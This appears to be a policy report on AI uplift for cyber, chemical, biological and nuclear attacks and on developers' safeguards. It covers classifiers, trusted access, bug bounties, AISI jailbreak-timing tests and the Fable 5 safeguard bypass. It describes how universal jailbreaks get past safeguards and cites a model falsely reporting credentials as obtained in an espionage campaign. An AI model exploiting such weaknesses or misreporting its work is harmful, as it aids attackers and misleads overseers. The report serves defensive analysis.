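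Attackers have also used models against real networks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as listing login details as obtained when they did not work. These are Anthropic's own estimates, and the company had an interest in appearing vigilant and in showing how capable its model was.

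None of this evidence measures uplift directly, because it includes no comparison group of attackers working without a model. A state-backed group could have hired people to do what Claude did, so it probably gained speed and the ability to handle more targets at once. The same is probably true of OpenAI's researchers, who were already skilled when they developed exploits with GPT-6 Cyber. The gain might be much larger for an amateur who could not otherwise have attempted a 32-step attack, but the institute's test included no amateurs.

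### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The public evidence on chemical weapons consists mostly of test scores. The UK AI Security Institute has a set of more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions, on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience average 48%. Models passed the equivalent biology baseline, 38%, in 2024 and now far exceed it. In its summary of the tests, the institute describes chemistry as "fast catching up". The questions cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique, so a good score is evidence that a model is a useful chemistry assistant, but little evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon. No trial comparable to the Boston trial has measured whether a model helps novices make a dangerous chemical.

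People who worry about chemical attacks often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the fear that AI tools could make such an attack easier for a similar group. The attack shows that a group outside any government can make a chemical weapon. But Aum's members included trained chemists, so the attack does not show how far a chatbot could replace them.

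There is even less evidence on radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical ability, but treats nuclear and radiological ability as a subject for further research. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so outside researchers can't easily test AI systems on it, and a government that did would have good reason not to publish the results. Getting the material is also a greater obstacle than it is for biological or chemical weapons. An attacker with AI advice would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a nuclear weapon, and states guard both closely. Radioactive sources for a cruder device are more widespread, in hospitals and industry, but an attacker would still have to obtain them.

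### How developers classify their own models

Developers have acted on weaker evidence than a trial showing uplift. Hindustan Times reported that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology that July. Claude Opus 4, one of the models that prompted these precautions, was among the models tested in the Boston trial, which found no significant gain in completing the core tasks. The precautions may still have been sensible, but such a classification often means that the company could not rule out a risk, not that it measured uplift.

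Anthropic's current policy uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significantly helping people with basic technical training to produce known weapons. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons, which could do far more damage. In its June 2026 technical report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but acknowledged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Another evaluator could reach the opposite verdict from the same findings.

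OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra in computer security is better supported than biology ratings, because the company had direct evidence that its models could find and exploit serious flaws. In biology, a developer has to rely on exams and stand-in tasks.

### Is the information already public?

The most common objection is that AI adds little to the existing risk. On this view, a model learns from published material, so it can only repeat what a determined person could find anyway, and the real barriers are materials and skill. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar argument after biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the companies said the answers reflected public information and did not enable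 real-world harm. Some independent scientists are also fairly unworried about today's chatbots. Enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of another New York Times article, quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, calling their net effect on biosecurity risk "relatively limited". He expects that models built specifically for biological research could change this.

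The trials fairly test the claim about public information, because the comparison groups could use the whole internet apart from AI. Novices with models scored more than five times as high on the virology exam and were much more likely to write a workable protocol. The two groups should have done equally well on these written tasks if public information were as useful as a model's answers. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting a synthesised answer, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". A model can also provide information the user would not have searched for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one for its developer, said that it answered questions he had not thought to ask.

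On the long virology task in Zhang's study, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the method, and having a model no longer gave an advantage. A sceptic could conclude that someone with the right paper does not need a chatbot. But an amateur working alone has nobody to pick out that paper, and finding it may be much of what the model contributes. The result is uncertain in any case, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to answer.

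Most novices in the Boston trial failed with or without a model. This supports the sceptics on skill, but less firmly than it first appears, because wrong advice caused some of the failures and better models can correct that. The trial also suggests that the skill barrier may be lower than specialists thought. They had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it.

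No trial has tested the claim about materials. The Boston researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and reagents, and left out the work of acquiring supplies and setting up. An attacker would have to do that work, then turn the result into a weapon and release it. RAND's Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on that path, and says the risk from start to finish is very hard to test. But an attacker could pay other laboratories to do parts of the work, and SFist reports that chatbots can help coordinate those steps. The objection about materials is weakest for cyberattacks, where attackers mainly need a computer and an internet connection.

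In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers reported that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases to design explosive devices, according to The Irish Times. This suggests that some violent groups already think AI models are worth asking for help. It does not prove that the models made Boko Haram more dangerous, and the explosive devices are conventional weapons.

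The organiser who wrote for METR advises against waiting for a trial to show large uplift before requiring safeguards, even though his own trial showed little. That trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. Safeguards also take months to develop, so a company that starts only after a bad result will have none ready. He proposes running such trials about every six months and relying on cheaper tests in between. If a trial then shows that a model needs stronger protection, a developer that still controls the model can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. He does not extend this argument to releases that the developer cannot reverse.

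## What safeguards do developers use, and what do they cost users?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check a request before, during and after the answer, and can change those checks at any time. The AI Security Institute classes identity checks as access safeguards, classifiers and trained refusals as system safeguards, and repairs of weaknesses found later as maintenance safeguards. These measures sometimes block honest users too, mostly biologists, chemists and security staff, because their ordinary work looks most like an attacker's.

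### One request to a hosted model

Suppose a man opens an account with Heron and asks it to help him grow a dangerous virus. Heron's developer knows little about him. The company requires an email address and a payment card, and it doesn't serve some countries. Thorough identity checks would put off many harmless customers, so the developer reserves these checks for people who want abilities that the public version withholds.

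His question next reaches an input classifier, which must use little compute because it reads every message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for Astra, describes one way to do this. A fast classifier decides only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or computer security. If it does, a slower model determines which kind of threat, if any, the answer would serve, and blocks high-risk answers.

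Heron may also refuse by itself. Developers train models on examples of requests to decline. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI can also switch on a stricter setting that makes Astra decline more requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose.

If Heron starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears and can cut it off partway. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while generating an answer. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs a separate check on it. The answer then either resumes or ends.

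A blocked question proves little about the man, who could be a student, so Heron's developer looks at his whole account, where requests that seem harmless one at a time may form a worrying pattern. OpenAI says it worries more about persistence than about a single bad answer, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting to build a biological weapon. Its automated systems pass some accounts on for deeper review, sometimes by a person. The company can then monitor the account more closely, switch it to the stricter setting, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the user. If the man used another company's app built on the model, banning that company's account would cut off all its customers. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one person.

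A banned user can take his question elsewhere. If the developer also reports him to the authorities, they can act against him directly. The developer has to decide how much suspicion justifies a report, and it can do serious harm by reporting too rarely or too readily. British Columbia's lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting accuses OpenAI of failing to alert the police. But a developer that reports too readily could cause the police to investigate an innocent vaccine researcher.

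Developers use maintenance safeguards when somebody finds a way past the others. OpenAI keeps a rapid-response team on call to investigate and repair new weaknesses, and reruns old attacks on new models to check that earlier repairs still work. Anthropic gives government testers in the United States and Britain direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helps them find weaknesses faster than an ordinary user could.

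### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described an unusually thorough public test of input and output classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They started with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for which content to allow and which to block. The chemistry version allows explanations of high-school chemistry and common medicines, and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

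The researchers used a model without refusal training to write thousands of example questions and answers, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden. They varied these by translating and rewording them, and added automatically generated attacks and a large amount of harmless material. They then trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the whole question. The output classifier scores the answer after every word or fragment of a word, estimating whether the finished text will be harmful, and stops the answer if the score gets too high. If a new threat appears, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

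To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 of them were active. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. It estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because Anthropic calibrated it using participants' self-reported hours.

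Participants submitted 113 reports, and none got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. When the researchers required similar detail, the best report got answers to five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across all their reports. One report at first appeared to succeed, but Anthropic traced the result to its own mistake in setting up the output classifier. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed that mistake.

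Partial success helps an attacker less than it might seem to, because a weapon project has many steps. In a simplified example, if an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. The steps are probably not independent, though, since a method that works on one question may well work on similar ones.

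Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers on a sample of the red team's prompts. An unprotected model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and a model with only trained refusals to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction, though trained refusals would probably work better against ordinary harmful requests than against prompts from people trying to defeat them.

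The prototype classifiers were far too strict to sell, as they would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. The researchers then built an improved version to block help with chemical weapons, training it on more harmless examples and a broader list of permitted content. It raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of new attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers.

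Those figures come from different classifiers. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the chemical-weapons version that customers might accept was tested only with automated attacks. When the researchers applied the improved method to all CBRN topics, the resulting classifier wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next classifier, which reads each answer together with the question because some answers look harmful only in context. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. Anthropic offset the increase by screening all traffic with a cheap classifier and sending only about a tenth of it to the expensive one. It later replaced the cheap classifier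 with a probe, a simple formula that costs almost nothing to run because it uses activations the model already computes.

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single new classifier. A rough calculation from the older overhead of 23.7% puts the added computation near 1%. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing no red-teamer found a method that got all eight target questions answered in full detail. The low refusal rate and the human testing apply to the same system, unlike in the 2025 study. But experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, after substantial effort with automated tools.

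### When the government knows what is dangerous

A company can write rules for biology and chemistry with help from outside scientists. But much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret, so a company may not know which questions about them to block and can't fully check its own classifier.

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to distinguish weapons work from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff tested Claude in a secure environment for a year, then wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let them share it with Anthropic. The company turned the list into a classifier, which it announced in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

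Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested a classifier for detecting weapons-related prompts on invented examples, because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not reveal its secrets. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

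The zero false positives offer limited reassurance, because together those percentages imply that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, or roughly 80 if there were 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons in the news from the Middle East. A further check that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as discussion of current events. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

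Anthropic promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). A developer in a country without such an agency to work with would have no comparable source. Even a company that has the NNSA's list can't tell what the agency left out. A regulator that demands proof of nuclear safeguards therefore needs an agency with access to the classified information to judge the evidence.

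### Honest users whom the safeguards refuse

A flag rate of 0.05% would produce 50,000 flags a day on a hypothetical service with 100 million daily exchanges. If 100 of the day's exchanges came from real attackers and the classifier caught all of them, the other 49,900 flags, or 99.8%, would be false. If the developer banned users after a single flag, almost all of those banned would be innocent.

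False refusals mainly affect a few professions. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays will probably never see one, but Sharma and colleagues found that even their improved classifiers made noticeably more mistakes on chemistry questions. OpenAI also deliberately restricts the help its models give the general public with some legitimate biology, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, which a vaccine laboratory may do every week.

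Results for Astra show how stricter safeguards affect biologists. In OpenAI's own test of the model's trained refusals, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In return, it handled 99.8% of the most dangerous requests safely, up from 94.3%. SecureBio tested Astra with more of its safeguards in place:

| SecureBio's test of biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
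|---|---|---|
| Refused, of those it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused, of harmless ones | 1% | 4.7% |

Astra stopped about 17 more of every hundred dangerous requests and about four more of every hundred harmless ones. Biologists ask harmless questions much more often than dangerous ones, so most of the additional requests Astra stopped could be harmless. The safeguard can still be worthwhile, because a refused biologist loses some time, while a successful attacker might start an epidemic. A developer needs to report both rows to show the safeguard's benefit and its burden on legitimate users.

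Security staff have complained more openly. Many of them found that the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The standard version of Astra completes only 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows whether attackers could use a flaw. Defenders write these programs to decide which of several hundred flaws to repair first. OpenAI also warned in September that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that don't appear to involve security.

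### Access for vetted users

A classifier cannot tell a virologist from an attacker from the question alone if both ask the same thing. Trusted access adds information about who is asking. The developer vets certain users and gives them access to capabilities that it denies to the public, so it can keep strict rules for everyone else.

OpenAI started its cybersecurity scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and in April added higher tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders. In August, it reorganized the scheme under the name Daybreak (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The last column below shows how many requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits, the models completed in OpenAI's own test.

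| Access | Intended users | Model in August 2026 | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer blocks | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Approved teams that research flaws or carry out authorised attacks | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Most defensive work is less extreme than the requests in that column, and Blue access helps much more with it. It raises Astra's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%, and for simulated attacks on a client's systems from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Blue access, Astra also completes every task in OpenAI's test of finding, analysing and patching flaws. It still completes only 3.5% of the advanced requests, as OpenAI intends.

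When Astra came out in September, OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities and planned to extend Blue access afterwards. In November it offered the more specialised GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. A separate biology scheme accepts organisations rather than individuals. OpenAI checks the institution and its plans, then monitors its use. OpenAI does not allow the most dangerous kinds of help under either scheme.

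### Who gets in, and who decides

OpenAI decides whom to approve, after verifying applicants' identities and having them sign legal statements about their work. The first testers to get Astra's full cyber abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name them. Without names, outsiders can't judge whether it chose well. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* has since named some of its customers, including NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland.

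The company also has a financial interest in approving applicants. Fortune reports that it sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. Carelessly approving an attacker might harm it badly, so it also has a reason to screen carefully. But a regulator would still have good reason to ask for the approval criteria and the number of applicants rejected.

Vetting can also favour large organisations. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that big companies can afford the compliance work, but the independent volunteers who maintain much of the software those companies depend on cannot. The volunteers then receive a flood of reports from automated tools they do not have. O'Shei, a programmer who teaches at a Paris university, still considers restricting access a practical response and welcomes a head start for some defenders.

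Individuals can apply for OpenAI's Daybreak, and *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. Approved security firms can also use the models on behalf of clients without giving those clients access. These measures help a small hospital or water company more than they help a volunteer who maintains a code library, unless the library counts as an essential service.

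Some security researchers with approved access also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Their argument is strongest where open-weight models are nearly as capable as the restricted ones. If the restricted model is much more capable, defenders with limited access to it may still be better off than attackers with none.

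### When a vetted account goes wrong

A vetted user may be dishonest or have their account stolen. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If 5,000 people have access and one in 1,000 is dishonest or loses control of an account, five attackers have abilities that the developer withholds from unvetted users. Background checks don't remove this risk. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before any trial, and his credentials would have satisfied most vetting schemes.

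OpenAI tries to prevent account theft and detect abuse. Since September 2026 it has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware key, a physical device that a thief would also have to steal. For GPT-6 Cyber, it checks whether the model's activity matches what the user has permission to do, and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. It also limits requests that could severely damage critical infrastructure, even from approved customers.

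If monitoring reveals abuse, OpenAI can suspend the account, but it can't take back an exploit that the user has already copied. Fast detection therefore matters more for vetted users than for the public, because the system should block the public's most dangerous requests. Developers also need separate evidence for each group. Heron's developer claimed only that a science graduate could not get dangerous help from the public version. For the laboratories it has vetted, it would have to show the Model Safety Office how it chose them, how well they protect their accounts and how quickly it would notice if one of them began working on a weapon.

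## How well do safeguards hold against determined users?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, but for some models its experts now need hours rather than minutes to find one. The protection this gives depends on the attacker, because safeguards that stop a curious student may barely delay a hired specialist.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

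AISI's clearest measurement compares safeguards in two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert red-teamer took about ten minutes to develop a single attack that made the first model comply with a high share of the biological misuse requests its developer had trained it to refuse. Developing one for the second model took more than seven hours. The two attacks worked about equally well, so AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the second took roughly 40 times as much effort.

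In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at AISI, Davies (2025) called expert time a rough measure and said the team was working on better ones. He said that in the ten-minute case the team used an attack that was already public. The ten minutes are therefore the time needed to apply a known method, while the seven hours probably include a search for a new one. Part of the increase may only mean that the second developer had blocked the public methods, which is still worth doing because most people would try those first.

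Making a model comply is also easier than getting useful help from it. AISI warns that its measure does not assess whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could follow them. Some novices in the Boston trial failed because of wrong advice, so an attack that counts as a success in AISI's tests could leave an amateur no closer to a weapon. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also describes the findings as results of controlled tests, not an assessment of real-world risk.

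### Why some safeguards last longer

The same model can be hard to jailbreak on one subject and easy on another. Davies described a model that his team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Developers have put most of their effort into a narrow set of dangers, so a company can publish impressive test results for a new model and then see users post its toxic answers online soon after release. Those posts are weak evidence about the model's biology safeguards, and a regulator can't treat a good result in biology as evidence about safeguards against other dangers.

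Companies differ widely too. Among the latest models in late 2025, some took Davies's team about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

More capable models were only slightly harder to trick in one test, even though they might be expected to understand better what a user is trying to do. AISI used data from a competition it ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which people attacked many models in a range of situations. Davies compared the models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

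Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. AISI's trends report, as quoted by Transformer, also says the differences are "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" went into the defences. The gap between five hours and ten minutes is better evidence for this than the weak correlation, because both times are for the same model, with the same intelligence. The correlation leaves nine-tenths of the variation unexplained, so it doesn't prove the point.

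If effort is the main reason some safeguards last longer than others, a developer whose safeguards last 30 minutes could probably match one whose safeguards last five hours by spending more. A legal requirement could then bring the weakest companies up to a level others have already reached, without a scientific advance.

Later results for biology are less precise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that persistent expert red-teamers could get the model itself to give forbidden biological help. OpenAI says a classifier identified the most important of these jailbreaks, and that the version released in April 2026 blocked all the serious ones its testers had found and confirmed. OpenAI does not say how many hours the experts needed.

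The largest public bounty test, Anthropic's 2025 trial of its prototype Constitutional Classifiers, also concerned CBRN weapons, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Davies's team has also found attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, reported them and helped the company fix them. A crowd can evidently spend thousands of hours and still miss weaknesses that a small team of full-time specialists would find.

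### Tests of cyber safeguards in 2026

AISI also tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, the institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work, and it got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but it misconfigured the version it gave AISI, so the institute could not check whether the final repairs worked, and the public has only OpenAI's account of them. OpenAI reports that the released version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak found and confirmed in its other outside tests.

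OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its next model, GPT-5.6. This effort shows that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but the hours spent don't measure how many weaknesses remain. Attackers can automate too, and in February 2026 AISI reported that automated attacks had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

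Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company's public model of June 2026, concludes that breaking its cyber safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. In one test of the underlying model's skill at exploiting software flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Nobody in the test was trying to evade them, so the result shows only that they catch undisguised requests well. The safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so the model may have done some useful work first.

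Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, describes tests by outsiders who did try to evade the safeguards. Testers from Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. They found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they produced one with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that such weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but it does not report a comparison that would show whether this is right.

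Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which could serve either attack or defence. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

| Tester and system | Subject | Effort | Universal jailbreak found? |
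|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, unnamed model | Biology | About 10 minutes | Yes |
| AISI, unnamed model released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours | Yes |
| Bounty participants, Anthropic's prototype classifiers | CBRN | About 4,700 hours in total | No |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Yes |
| Trajectory Labs, Claude Fable 5.1 | Cyber | About 74 hours | No |

The testers and tasks were different, and AISI's staff might have been faster, so these results don't show that Fable 5.1 is at least twelve times as hard to break as GPT-5.5. Even if Trajectory Labs' testers found universal jailbreaks at random, once every 25 hours on average, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none in 74 hours. Their failure is therefore good evidence that they would need more than about 25 hours on average, but it doesn't establish that they would need hundreds.

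### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is also the clearest case so far of a government acting on a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of trusted partners could use. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

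Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. It had already said in its first statement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), that other models offered this level of ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, but other researchers could repeat a comparison with models sold to the public.

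Anthropic says the bypass unlocked only requests within what it calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A jailbreak is minor if it unlocks only something within this margin, and narrow harmful if it unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

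Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic does not describe what CAISI did. If CAISI's opinion was as favourable as Anthropic reports, the government had stopped a widely used model over a weakness that its own testers did not consider typical of the model's safeguards.

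Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain the method. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, even if it works for many kinds of attack.

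Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. That score makes sense for a flaw that defenders have had years to repair. But Anthropic also counts other AI models among the existing tools so, as with the marginal-risk definition, weak safeguards at one company make a jailbreak of another company's model look less serious.

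### Seven hours in other hands

The expert who took seven hours was on a team that had spent about two years attacking models and had earlier methods to draw on. A novice without that experience might take weeks, or never succeed. No published test has measured how long novices take, so nobody can reliably estimate their time from the expert's. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's bounty, whose participants failed although they were probably more motivated and skilled than an average user.

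A novice also risks losing the account before finding a method. Trajectory Labs' testers sent about 88 requests an hour, and at that pace a user would send more than 600 in seven hours. If, for example, one suspicious request in 200 led to a ban, the chance of making 600 such requests without being banned would be about 5%. Testers working with the developer's permission don't face that risk, so the hours they need understate how hard an attack would be for a real attacker. But if banned users can easily open another account, bans do little more than delay them.

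At $300 an hour, an organised group could hire an expert to do the seven hours of work for about $2,100. A safeguard that took 100 times as long to break would take one person about four months and cost $210,000, which a state or a successful ransomware gang could afford. Such a group can also spread its work over many accounts. Safeguards at the level AISI has measured therefore can't be the main defence against well-funded attackers. This matters more for cyberattacks, where a model can speed up even a skilled group, than for biology, where a state has its own specialists.

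Once someone shares a working method, nobody else has to spend the seven hours. AISI's ten-minute result illustrates this, since its expert used an attack that others had already published. Suppose that 1,000 people want dangerous help from a model and ten of them could find a universal jailbreak unaided. If one of the ten posts it online, all 1,000 may be able to use it until the developer blocks it. Anthropic's draft scale gives the top score for ease of discovery to any method that is already public, so the same jailbreak can become more serious once it is published.

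How much harm a jailbreak causes depends on how quickly the developer responds. Developers can see public methods too, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone at once. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it pays outside researchers through a bounty programme to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A method that a criminal group keeps secret helps fewer people but may keep working for much longer.

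Repairing safeguards quickly protects better against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. Someone trying to make a pathogen would probably need advice over weeks or months, so a way around the safeguards that works for only three days may not help them much. But an attacker with a model that can exploit software flaws might break into several networks in that time, and repairing the safeguards afterwards would not remove the attacker from those networks.

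### If every safeguard can be broken

Some critics conclude from AISI's record that requiring adequate safeguards is pointless because no developer could meet the requirement. The premise is sound. Davies said that attackers grew more sophisticated each time defenders made progress, and he thought developers were a long way from stopping dedicated attackers. Anthropic agrees that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. A law that required a model to have no universal jailbreak would effectively ban every model able to give dangerous help.

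The usual reply is that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable, because it can deter casual attackers and give someone a chance to notice determined ones. OpenAI argues similarly in its report on GPT-5.6 that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. It says it has placed barriers throughout the chain, so that an attacker who completes one step will still fail at a later one. This is plausible where the barriers work differently, as a refusal and an account ban do. It is less convincing if one universal jailbreak gets past several of them together, as AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 apparently did.

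Critics who say that determined users can get past safeguards are largely right about well-funded groups, and about companies whose safeguards users can break in half an hour. The case for safeguards is stronger against lone amateurs, particularly in biology, where the best safeguards have improved most and an attacker needs help for longest. A model's advice would also make the most difference to these amateurs, so safeguards that stop most of them would prevent a good part of the risk that models add.

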